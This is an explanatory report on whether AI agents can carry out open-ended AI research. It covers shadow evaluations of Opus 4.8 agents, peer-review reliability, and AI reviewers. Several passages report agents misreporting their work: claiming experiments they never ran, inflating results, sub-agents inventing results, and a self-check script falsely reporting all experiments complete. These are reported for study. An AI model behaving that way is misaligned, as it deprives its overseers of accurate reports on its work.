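No experiment has isolated the reason, so every explanation is partly conjecture. Part of it is simple statistics. Extra attempts help most when a grader can reliably pick out the successes, and a proof checker can. With noisy training runs, more attempts also produce more false successes, and each real one takes longer to confirm. To detect an improvement of d standard deviations with the usual error rates, a researcher needs about

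n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

runs of each version. That is 16 runs for an improvement of one standard deviation and 63 for half of one.

It is less certain that noise is the main obstacle in practice, though the speedruns offer some evidence that it is. Prime Intellect gave its agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. But noise doesn't explain why Fable 5 could not reproduce SDPO from the paper, or why a data generator sat idle for a whole run. Both were failures to build and debug a working system, and a proof doesn't require one.

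Developers also train models heavily on problems with checkable answers. An agent can test a step in a proof by thinking about it, but it has to wait for a training run to test a machine learning idea. Both factors probably help agents in mathematics, though nobody has measured by how much.

The comparison is also unfair for reasons unrelated to the two fields. An unreleased Anthropic model found the invariant subspace counterexample, while InnovationEval's main test used two public models that their developers have since replaced. Epoch AI chose its task before it knew the outcome, but the famous theorems are the successes from an unknown number of attempts. A collection such as FrontierMath: Open Problems allows a fairer count because it lists its problems before anyone has solved them.

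METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined public discoveries in several fields in August, before the autumn's proofs. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, while the pace in optimization had not changed dramatically. METR warns that AI companies may be making discoveries they don't disclose. They have more reason to withhold results in machine learning, where a better training method is a commercial advantage, than in mathematics, where a famous theorem is good publicity.

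## What do agents produce when given only a research question?

In the most detailed test so far, two agents each had six days to answer an open research question. Both wrote complete papers with working experiments, but the researchers who set the questions rejected both papers. The agents did the engineering themselves, but they dropped promising ideas after small tests and kept polishing weak results. Two papers are too few to show how often such agents fail, so the logs of what the agents did are more informative than the grades.

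### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied what agents do when they can't check whether they have succeeded, as they could when optimizing a metric or writing a proof. They took the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but had not made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then graded its answer as if they were reviewing for the conference. In this method, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question, whereas an ordinary conference reviewer has a few hours and often works in a different area.

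One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's personality can be measured and controlled using directions in the space of its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. For example, training a model to be more cheerful changes its weights, and that change can be treated as a direction. The agent had to supply a method, evidence on whether traits can be combined independently, and at least one test on a behavior it had not trained the model for.

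The other question, from the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions about a table of data without any training on that table. Suppose a hospital uses one and its mix of patients changes. The predictions may get worse, but the hospital won't know until it sees the patients' outcomes. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy has dropped, but not when the data have changed without hurting accuracy. The detector also had to use a property specific to this type of model.

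In both cases, people chose the question and said what an answer should contain. The agent still had to choose the hypotheses, data and standard of evidence, and decide when the work was good enough.

Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had a cloud computer, web access, $3,000 for model use and separate credit for GPUs. They could check their remaining time and money at any time and delegate work to sub-agents. One sub-agent acted as a blind reviewer and saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

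People intervened three times. They worked around a software bug, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for a more readable rewrite of each paper.

### The personas run

The personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods but spent about five. It quickly tried one method, got some encouraging results and set the other two aside. The instructions set a minimum of 48 hours before writing could begin, but a sub-agent could waive it by rating the exploration as sufficient.

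The agent set out to show that a trait trained into a model would also change behavior outside the training. An early test found no such effect, so the agent dropped that claim and used its computing power to confirm the negative result on more models. The blind reviewer scored the first draft 3 out of 10. In response, the agent ran some of the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for, including one that gave the same training budget to a rival method, which steers a model's internal activity without changing its weights. With equal budgets, changing the weights worked no better than steering, which overturned the paper's main claim.

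The agent then reported that it had finished, although its own review still rated the paper below a weak accept. When given another day, it spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed decisively. It recorded the failure and stopped, having used just over a third of its $3,000 budget.

The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind could work. Ten rounds of AI review and revision each ended in a weak reject. It submitted its final draft two hours before the extended deadline, with 59% of its model budget unspent.

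Both agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis and moved on to safer ones as their small tests failed. Small tests are a bad basis for dropping a hypothesis. A test with five runs of each version, for instance, would detect an improvement of half a standard deviation only about one time in eight. An agent that gives every idea one test of that size will discard most of its good ideas, and if it tests the best ones first, it will end up writing about the weakest.

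### Why the authors rejected the papers

The table shows the grades, which the lead author of each original paper assigned.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

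Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, objected most to its central argument. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. Nguyen's experience confirms that those signals don't work, so the individual results are probably right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The agent recommended a detector that uses only the model's outputs, which Nguyen considered a copy of published work. The detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

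David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called the experiments "bizarre". The agent had picked five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a principled reason, and its results did not hold up when it expanded the list to ten. It trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list of typical vocabulary. A model that had only learned the vocabulary would therefore seem to have acquired the trait.

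Both papers also ran past the conference's nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

### Five ways of going wrong

Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of two of the study's leaders. They identify five recurring failures.

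The agents had poor judgment about what makes research publishable. They relied on small hand-made or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Their blind reviewer noticed many of the problems the experts later raised. But it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. They gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

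The agents did not respond creatively when an approach ran into trouble. Both graders found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But when a test failed, the agents rarely designed a better one or looked at the question differently. Instead, they narrowed their claims and added caveats. The personas agent's own reviewer complained of "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers."

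Neither agent abandoned its approach and started again, even after repeated negative reviews, although both reran experiments and corrected errors. They could have had a sub-agent start fresh, with no information about the failed attempts, but they rarely did. The personas agent's plan still contained two methods it had set aside, so it could have started again without a new idea.

The agents managed their resources badly. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human writing how long work takes, and don't account for the fact that an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

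Finally, the agents stopped following instructions as the days went by. Besides exceeding the page limit and cutting exploration short, one agent never used its paid credit for the best reviewing tool. The agents may have lost the rules when their context was compacted, as probably happened in the PostTrainBench run with the forbidden models.

These failures overlap, so there may be fewer separate weaknesses than the list suggests. For example, an agent that wrongly thinks it is short of time will explore too little, test ideas on too small a scale and avoid starting over. The study's coauthors disagree about the underlying cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

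### What went well

The agents ran hundreds of experiments, retrieved reviews by email and produced typeset papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the TabPFN agent found and fixed the fault. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle that needed human help. This success with engineering is not surprising, because the same group's earlier agent had built and shipped an iPhone app in a similar setup.

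Both graders were impressed by the literature review, but little of it reached the final papers, which cited 16 and 36 works, compared with 52 and 69 in the human papers.

The personas paper also had one result that interested Africa. Training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found no general bad behavior when it trained a model only on the style of such answers. But Africa suspected that the training data were too limited to produce the bad behavior in any case, so this result may also come from an underpowered test.

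Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, which they define as hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a better story. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and supplied code to reproduce every result. Sub-agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case.

The record in the shadow evaluations is better than in InnovationEval, where both agents inflated their results. It also contrasts with Welleck's benchmark of follow-up papers in the natural sciences, where the same model, Opus 4.8, failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers. In nine of them, it claimed work it had not done. An AI judge applied that check, which is stricter because any mismatch between a paper and its code counts as a failure. The instruction to double-check may have helped in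 the shadow evaluations, but two runs are too few to show that this kind of misconduct is rare.

### What the collaborators had predicted

Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's coauthors predicted how the agents would do. They knew the scaffold but not the research questions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. Eleven also predicted which events would appear in the logs of at least one run, and all twelve answered a question about shortcuts.

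| Event | Expected by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 | Yes |
| A loop of errors the agent can't resolve | 9 of 11 | No |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 | None found in the logs |
| Obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 | Yes |
| Invented results | 6 of 11 | By sub-agents only, and corrected |
| Lying about an experiment | 4 of 11 | None in the final papers |
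| A catastrophic action | 2 of 11 | No, though one agent saved an access token in its code repository |

The collaborators correctly predicted how the agents would do on the research but underestimated their engineering. Seven of the twelve said that if the agents fell short, creativity and judgment would be the main reason.

They also gave a median 60% chance of reaching a more moderate standard. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) concludes that both medians "held up", but two papers can hardly confirm or refute a 30% forecast. It is also debatable whether the agents met the moderate standard. The survey defined it as a novel and defensible answer, or one that impresses the reviewer, but Nguyen found only one "respectable" result in the TabPFN paper.

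### The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether OpenClaw was to blame. Whenever the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed its paper, and the scaffold gave the agent the review and had it continue.

Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and began testing a solution at a larger scale only when little remained. A few hundred dollars were left for the writing. The draft had misformatted figures, no appendix and no new contribution. But Sol found a dataset with a real change in it, whereas the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. Sol also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly.

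The two models mismanaged their budgets in opposite ways, but both ran underpowered experiments. The rerun therefore makes it less likely that a quirk of OpenClaw caused the poor research, although Kirgis and colleagues report no expert grades for Sol's draft.

### Was the test fair?

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the study. One member of the study's core team, Stephan Rabanser, is also an author of the human TabPFN paper. Some preference for their own approach is visible in a side comment by Africa, which he would have left out of a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". But bias would have to have lowered one paper's score by two points out of six and the other's by three to explain why they were rejected rather than borderline accepted. The blind AI reviewer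 had no competing paper and made many of the same criticisms. However, it never accepted a draft, so it is unclear whether it would have recognized a good one.

The agents also had to deliver a paper and had no option to report failure. Kirgis and colleagues concede that this may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to write up a negative result. The requirement would explain why an agent submitted a weak paper at all, but not why the personas agent stopped exploring 37 hours earlier than it had planned.

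The human authors took months and used far more computing power than the agents, but the agents had only one question from each paper to answer, and their budgets followed the authors' own estimates. The Opus agents left most of their money unspent, so more time would probably not have helped them. Sol, however, ran out of money and might have done better with more.

The scaffold had faults. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. But the run with fewer restarts was not clearly better, and Sol had similar problems without the bug. Still, a reader of AI as Normal Technology objected that budgeting, keeping to a goal and deciding when to stop belong to the scaffold as much as to the model. The objection is fair for some failures, since software could easily enforce a page limit or stop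 an agent from starting to write before hour 48. It is harder to see how software could make an agent choose better data. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after their pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on a single run and fixed none of the basic problems. In the survey, three collaborators thought a stronger scaffold would have prevented a failure, eight said maybe, and one ruled it out.

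The core team is publicly skeptical that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, as both the study and the newsletter acknowledge. MINT Lab reports that team member Arvind Narayanan doubts that optimizing metrics on a large scale can lead to such improvement, but is "very open" to the possibility that the limits on judgment and creativity will shift quickly. These views could have influenced which papers the team chose and how it interpreted the logs, though hardly the hours and dollars the agents used. The team published the reviews and the survey but withheld the detailed logs of the project whose human paper was still unpublished, so outsiders can fully check only the personas run. The team now wants people who disagree with it to join the core team for later studies.

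### Have newer models done better?

Kirgis and colleagues planned further shadow evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but they do not appear to have published any by early December 2026. They left Fable 5 out of the original study because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, classifiers screened prompts about AI model engineering before they reached Fable 5, and blocked some or sent them to Opus 4.8 instead. A test of Fable 5 could therefore have been partly a second test of Opus 4.8.

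The closest evidence on newer models comes from Welleck's benchmark, where no paper met every condition. A single missing record is enough to fail a paper, and 128 of the 135 papers had inadequate files or records. The models differed more in the share of direction-specific requirements they met, which include the scientific goals and the required files. Opus 4.8 met 60%, Claude Opus 5.5 met 80% and GPT-6 Astra met 84%. Astra met at least 90% of the scientists' success conditions on four of its 15 papers, Opus 5.5 on three and Opus 4.8 on none. Astra passed the integrity check on 11 papers. However, Astra was also the judge, which may have favored it.

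Some of the old failures persist. The benchmark's makers read the logs of 64 runs and found insufficient backtracking in 34. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed its efficiency target and done worse on all three new materials, but still wrote the paper. In 58 runs, the agent checked its own work too leniently. For example, Fable 5 wrote a program to check that it had run every planned experiment, but took the list from its launch script rather than its plan. The program reported 41 of 41 complete, although the script was missing four planned experiments.

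These tasks also state every condition for success in advance, which the shadow evaluations did not. The newest models' higher marks show that they are better at carrying out a detailed research assignment, but the marks are weaker evidence that the models have learned to judge for themselves what a good paper needs.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) gave agents even more freedom by letting them choose their own questions. The agents wrote five papers, which two AI models reviewed. Both reviewers rated correctness highly, at 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5, but gave novelty only 3.0 and 2.2 and clarity 2.3 and 2.0. They mostly considered the papers good enough for a workshop or close to it, and at best borderline for a main conference. No human expert graded the papers in this comparison, but Africa and Nguyen saw a similar mix of competent work, modest novelty and poor writing.

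### What two rejections can establish

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each paper, and the papers are independent, the chance that it fails twice is

(1 − p)²

Two rejections are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an agent that succeeds on as many as 78% of such papers, because that agent would fail both times in about 5% of such studies. An agent with a 60% success rate would fail both times in 16% of them. The result is evidence against near-certain success, since an agent that succeeds 95% of the time would fail twice in only one study in 400. To bring the upper limit on the success rate below 10%, Kirgis and colleagues would need 29 rejections in a row. Sol's run doesn't count as a third independent case because it repeated one of the questions.

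The newsletter's headline, that agents "can't yet" do open-ended AI research, is therefore stronger than the grades support, though the essay calls the findings tentative. The logs provide better evidence. They show that the Opus agents did not change course even though they had working code, unspent money and reviews that identified the main flaws. A lack of code, money or feedback therefore doesn't explain these two failures. Sol and many agents on Welleck's benchmark behaved similarly, so it is unlikely that both failures were flukes.

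The logs can't show how far the agents are below a human researcher, because no researcher was given the same question, six days and no colleagues to talk to. Under those conditions, many capable people might also have returned a paper that the original authors would reject. The original authors aren't an equal comparison, since they had chosen questions that suited their expertise and had carried the work far enough to submit it.

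## How reliable are the judges of open-ended research?

A single verdict from human or AI reviewers is weak evidence of a research paper's quality. When two committees at a leading conference judged the same papers, each rejected about half of what the other accepted. One AI reviewer matched human decisions about as well as a second committee does, but it was far more lenient. Both human and AI reviewers can miss serious faults if they read the paper without the code and data behind it.

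The table compares four ways of judging work that has no answer key.

| Method | What it can detect | What can fool it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind peer review | Weak arguments, missing comparisons, old ideas | Faults that show only in the code or data | About an hour per reviewer |
| AI review of the paper | Many of the same faults, on every draft | Polished writing and plausible claims | Very little |
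| Rubric | Missing pieces that its author thought of | Work that meets the list but has other faults | Many hours to write each list |
| Inspection of code and data | Invented results, skipped experiments | Honest work on an unimportant question | Skilled time on every paper |

### Two committees, the same papers

In blind peer review, experts score a paper without knowing who wrote it. As chairs of NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence sent a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and 166 papers completed the process. They revisit the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

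| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 21 |
| First committee rejected | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or about a quarter, and most of their agreement was about papers to reject. The second committee accepted 51% of the papers that the first had accepted and 18% of those it had rejected. If the committees had chosen at random, the second would have accepted about a quarter of the papers that the first had accepted.

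NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was much larger. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that rerunning the review process would again have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

Cortes and Lawrence trace the disagreement to the reviewers' personal opinions. They split each score into three parts:

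score = shared quality + reviewer's strictness + personal opinion

Shared quality is whatever all reviewers of a paper see in it. After adjusting for how strict each reviewer is, shared quality and personal opinion account for almost equal amounts of the variance in scores (1.28 and 1.27). About half of this remaining variation therefore depends on who happened to review the paper.

More reviewers should help. If three reviewers' opinions were independent, the average scores from two committees would have a correlation of

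1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75

The actual correlation was 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee may influence one another when they discuss a paper, in which case their three opinions provide less information than three independent ones.

Scores had no relation to citations seven years later among the accepted papers, though rejected papers with higher scores did get more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are only a rough measure of a paper's worth, and there may be no exact one. An article in Communications of the ACM reports that even coauthors disagree about the quality of their own papers.

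Different graders might therefore have given the two shadow-evaluation papers somewhat higher marks. But both got low marks, and reviewers judge weak papers more reliably than strong ones.

### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

The best-known AI-written paper to be accepted came from the AI Scientist, a system developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, describes the system. It proposes ideas, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it.

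It has two modes. In the template-based mode, people supply a working program, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The system proposes variations and runs up to five experiments one after another, at about $10 to $15 per paper. In the template-free mode, it gets only a broad topic, writes the first program itself, and works through four stages (a prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests of which parts matter), branching from its best attempts at each stage. This mode is closer to open-ended research because people have not chosen the method and data beforehand.

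Lu and colleagues used the template-free mode to write three papers for a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading AI conference. The workshop received 43 papers, and its reviewers knew that some were AI-written but not which. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the usual threshold for acceptance. Sakana AI notes that this paper scored higher than 55% of the human-written ones. The researchers then withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance.

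The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Lu and colleagues thought that none of their three papers was good enough for the main conference.

The accepted paper also had faults that its reviewers apparently missed. It reported that a change to training doesn't help a model handle unfamiliar arithmetic expressions. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the Nature paper, reports that about 57% of the test questions also appeared in the training data, so most of them weren't unfamiliar. The researchers found this by examining the code, and the reviews they published don't mention it. The accepted paper was also unclear about which part of the model the change applied to. One reviewer's summary names the wrong part, and another reviewer admitted they might well have misunderstood central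 parts of the paper.

### Why the number of rejections matters

Suppose each paper from a weak system has a 10% chance of acceptance. If its developer submits 20, the chance that at least one is accepted is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The developer can then announce that an AI-written paper passed peer review. Readers who don't know about the rejections can't tell this system from one whose only submission was accepted.

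Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting all three submissions and stating that they tried no other venue. But with only one acceptance in three, the 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

People also selected the papers before submission. Yamada and colleagues report that the system generated 161 ideas for the workshop, and people chose three. The system then made 30 attempts at the experiments for those ideas and 37 write-ups, from which people picked the final three papers. They checked that the ideas suited the workshop, that the code worked and that the formatting was right. Yamada and colleagues correctly point out that the same papers would have existed without this filtering, but somebody would still have had to find them among the others. The acceptance shows that the system can produce a workshop paper, but not that it can recognize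 which of its papers to submit.

Readers also need to know how much people contributed. Yamada and colleagues, who are not neutral because their own system competes with these, say that people wrote or edited parts of the papers that a system called Carl submitted elsewhere, and that people steered the experiments of another system, Zochi.

### An AI reviewer as accurate as a committee

The AI Scientist includes an Automated Reviewer, in which OpenAI's o4-mini writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into one decision. Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's, and used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment to see how well a second human committee does. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so guessing scores 50%.

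| Judge | Accepted papers it rejected | Rejected papers it accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 52% | 17% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, on papers from 2025 | 17% | 52% | 66% |

Human committees and the Automated Reviewer have the same balanced accuracy, but the committees reject more good papers and the Automated Reviewer accepts more weak ones. This difference matters when most of the papers are weak. Suppose that 10 of 100 agent-written papers deserve acceptance. At these rates, a human committee would accept about 5 of the good papers and 15 of the others, while the Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 of the good papers and 47 of the others. About 25% of the papers accepted by the committee would be good, compared with about 15% of those accepted by the Automated Reviewer.

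The leniency comes partly from the prompt. In a smaller test, adding an instruction to reject when uncertain cut the share of rejected papers that the AI accepted from 45% to 18%, but raised the share of accepted papers that it rejected from 15% to 41%, so balanced accuracy barely changed. An AI reviewer's acceptance rate therefore depends largely on how its prompt is written. The Automated Reviewer rejected all three workshop papers when it used its normal prompt for a top conference. After the researchers adjusted the prompt for a workshop, it accepted the same one that the human reviewers had liked.

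The comparison with people is inexact because the two sets of papers came from different conferences. The AI also reviewed the final versions of accepted papers but the original versions of rejected ones, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

### ResearchArena

Reviewers who can open an agent's files find faults that don't show in the agent's paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ResearchArena, a simple scaffold in which agents choose an idea, test it and write it up. Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in total.

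An AI tool called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer first scored each paper from the text alone. Then all three agents reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files together. The table gives the average scores out of 10 and the share of papers in which the researchers found each kind of fault.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
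|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper doesn't match code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned work missing | 18% | 21% | 33% |

When judges read only the text, Claude Code's papers scored about the same as the average human submission to ICLR 2025 (5.42). When they could also open the files, Claude Code's lead over Codex almost disappeared. Codex ran small studies and reported them honestly. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but sometimes reported results for comparisons it had never run.

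The ranking of topics changed too. When the reviewer saw only the text, Codex and Kimi Code scored higher on topics that need graphics processors, such as computer vision, but when reviewers saw the files, both scored higher on the other topics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents write better-looking papers in well-known fields like vision, but that the experiments there are harder to run correctly.

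The files may not explain the whole drop in scores, because the reviewers changed too. A cleaner test would have had the same reviewers score the papers with and without the files. The researchers also call the first two kinds of fault "fabricated", which is too strong for some cases, such as a setting that differs between the paper and the code or a reference with the wrong details.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. But they mainly checked the papers for integrity rather than novelty, and they had access to the AI reviews while doing so. They report no independent human scores, so the study can't show how closely AI and human judges agree on agent-written work.

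On 200 human-written ICLR papers, the human reviewers' average scores for accepted and rejected papers differed by 1.52 points, while the Stanford tool's differed by 0.25. If the tool's scores follow bell curves, it would rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 60% of the time. In its written reviews, it favored accepting 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. Claude Code's match with the average human score is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its papers.

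Access to files doesn't settle whether a judge should give credit for honest negative results, because that depends on what the judge is supposed to reward. Both kinds of AI review gave agents such credit, which Zhang and colleagues think human reviewers would not do. But the workshop that accepted the AI Scientist's paper was looking for negative results, and its reviewers praised the one the paper reported.

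### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a list of separate requirements, which makes judging more consistent and shows where a paper falls short. PaperBench, which Zhang and colleagues mention, uses rubrics to grade agents on reproducing 20 published papers. The rubric's author knows what a good result looks like when the task is to reproduce a published paper, but has to guess when the question is new, as Welleck's scientists did when they set conditions for papers not yet written.

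A judge following a rubric can't credit discoveries or penalize faults that the rubric's writer didn't anticipate. A rubric for the AI Scientist's arithmetic study, for example, might have required a separate test set. The paper had one, so a judge reading only the text would have marked that item as met despite the 57% overlap between the training and test data.

Requiring a paper to pass every item also magnifies small errors in judging. If a rubric has 20 items and the judge has an independent 98% chance of judging each one correctly, a perfect paper passes all 20 only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Partial credit reduces this problem but allows a paper with one fatal flaw to score well. FrontierCode uses a sensible compromise in which only blockers, the faults that would make a maintainer refuse a change, reduce the score to zero.

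### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

Judging a proposal takes much less work than judging a finished project, but the two judgments can differ. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, experts rated AI-written research ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

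In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher got a random idea within their preferred topics and spent about 103 hours on it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Other experts reviewed the resulting papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores are out of 10.

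| | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores did, but the human ideas' final lead isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers overrated the AI proposals, and weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

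Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. But the human ideas benefited from the same optimism and kept most of their scores, so optimism alone doesn't explain why the AI ideas lost more.

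Six of the AI proposals also called for human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. A plan to recruit native speakers of several languages was a major reason for one of these ideas' high excitement score. When Si and colleagues excluded the six ideas, they still found a significantly larger drop for the AI ideas. Poor execution is also an unlikely explanation, because the two groups of projects scored the same on code quality and almost the same on following the original idea.

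The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and all concerned ways of prompting language models. Newer models may propose better ideas, but the lesson about judging is more likely to last, because proposal scores were only weakly related to final scores in most cases. Choosing the proposals reviewers like best may therefore do little to find the best projects.

Carrying out each idea cost about $2,700 in pay ($20 an hour plus a $600 bonus) before computing costs, compared with about $210 for reviewing the result.

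### The case for AI judges

Human review of agent-written papers can cost far more than producing them. Si and colleagues paid reviewers $50 per review. At that rate, four human reviews of each of ResearchArena's 117 papers would have cost about $23,000, while agents produced the papers for about $1,000. If agents write thousands of papers, people can closely read only a sample, but AI reviewers can read every paper and check every reference and log.

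AI judging is also repeatable, because a tester can use the same model and prompt next year, whereas a conference committee changes each time. AI judges are probably improving. In Yamada and colleagues' comparison, balanced accuracy was 54% for GPT-4o, 58% for GPT-4.1 and 72% for o4-mini. Each figure could be off by about 12 points. All three models are far behind current ones, so these results may understate what AI reviewers can now do.

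An AI judge that disagrees with people isn't necessarily wrong, either. If two committees' scores have a correlation of 0.55, even a judge who knew the exact quality both were trying to measure would have a correlation of only about 0.74 (the square root of 0.55) with either committee, because each committee's scores also reflect chance differences of opinion.

These are good reasons to use AI judges, but a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In an example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that both choose papers by counting the references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Human reviewers have different blind spots, so one may catch a flaw that another misses. An AI judge tends to repeat its mistakes, so taking five reviews from one model reduces random variation but not the errors that all five share. An agent that can consult the judge while revising also has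 many chances to find those errors.

AI judges are most useful for questions with factual answers, such as whether a reported number matches the logs or a cited paper exists. In ResearchArena, the AI reviewers with file access rated Codex highest on integrity and Kimi Code lowest, which was consistent with the faults the researchers confirmed by hand. Novelty is harder for AI judges to assess. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviews focus too much on technical validity and give novelty less attention than expert reviews do. The shadow evaluations couldn't show whether their blind AI reviewer recognizes good work, because it never accepted a draft. Testers who rely on an AI judge should therefore have experts grade a random sample of the same papers, including some the AI rated highly and some it rated poorly.

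## Do agents do worse when feedback is slow and judgment is needed?

Agents do worse on tasks that need judgment than on tasks with checkable answers, and METR found this again in November 2026. Agents' judgment seems to be improving, but there is too little data to tell whether it is improving as fast as their coding. The effect of slow feedback is even less certain, because METR's tasks don't separate it from other difficulties.

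### How the tasks and the people move a time horizon

METR mainly measures progress on checkable tasks by an agent's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. The result depends on which tasks METR chooses and which people it times.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is four hours, which is halfway between the two lengths on the logarithmic scale that METR uses. If the tester gives the same agent different 16-hour tasks, on which it succeeds only 10% of the time, the horizon falls to 2.5 hours. If the tester keeps the original tasks but times people who work twice as fast, the tasks are recorded as half an hour and eight hours long, and the same agent's horizon is two hours.

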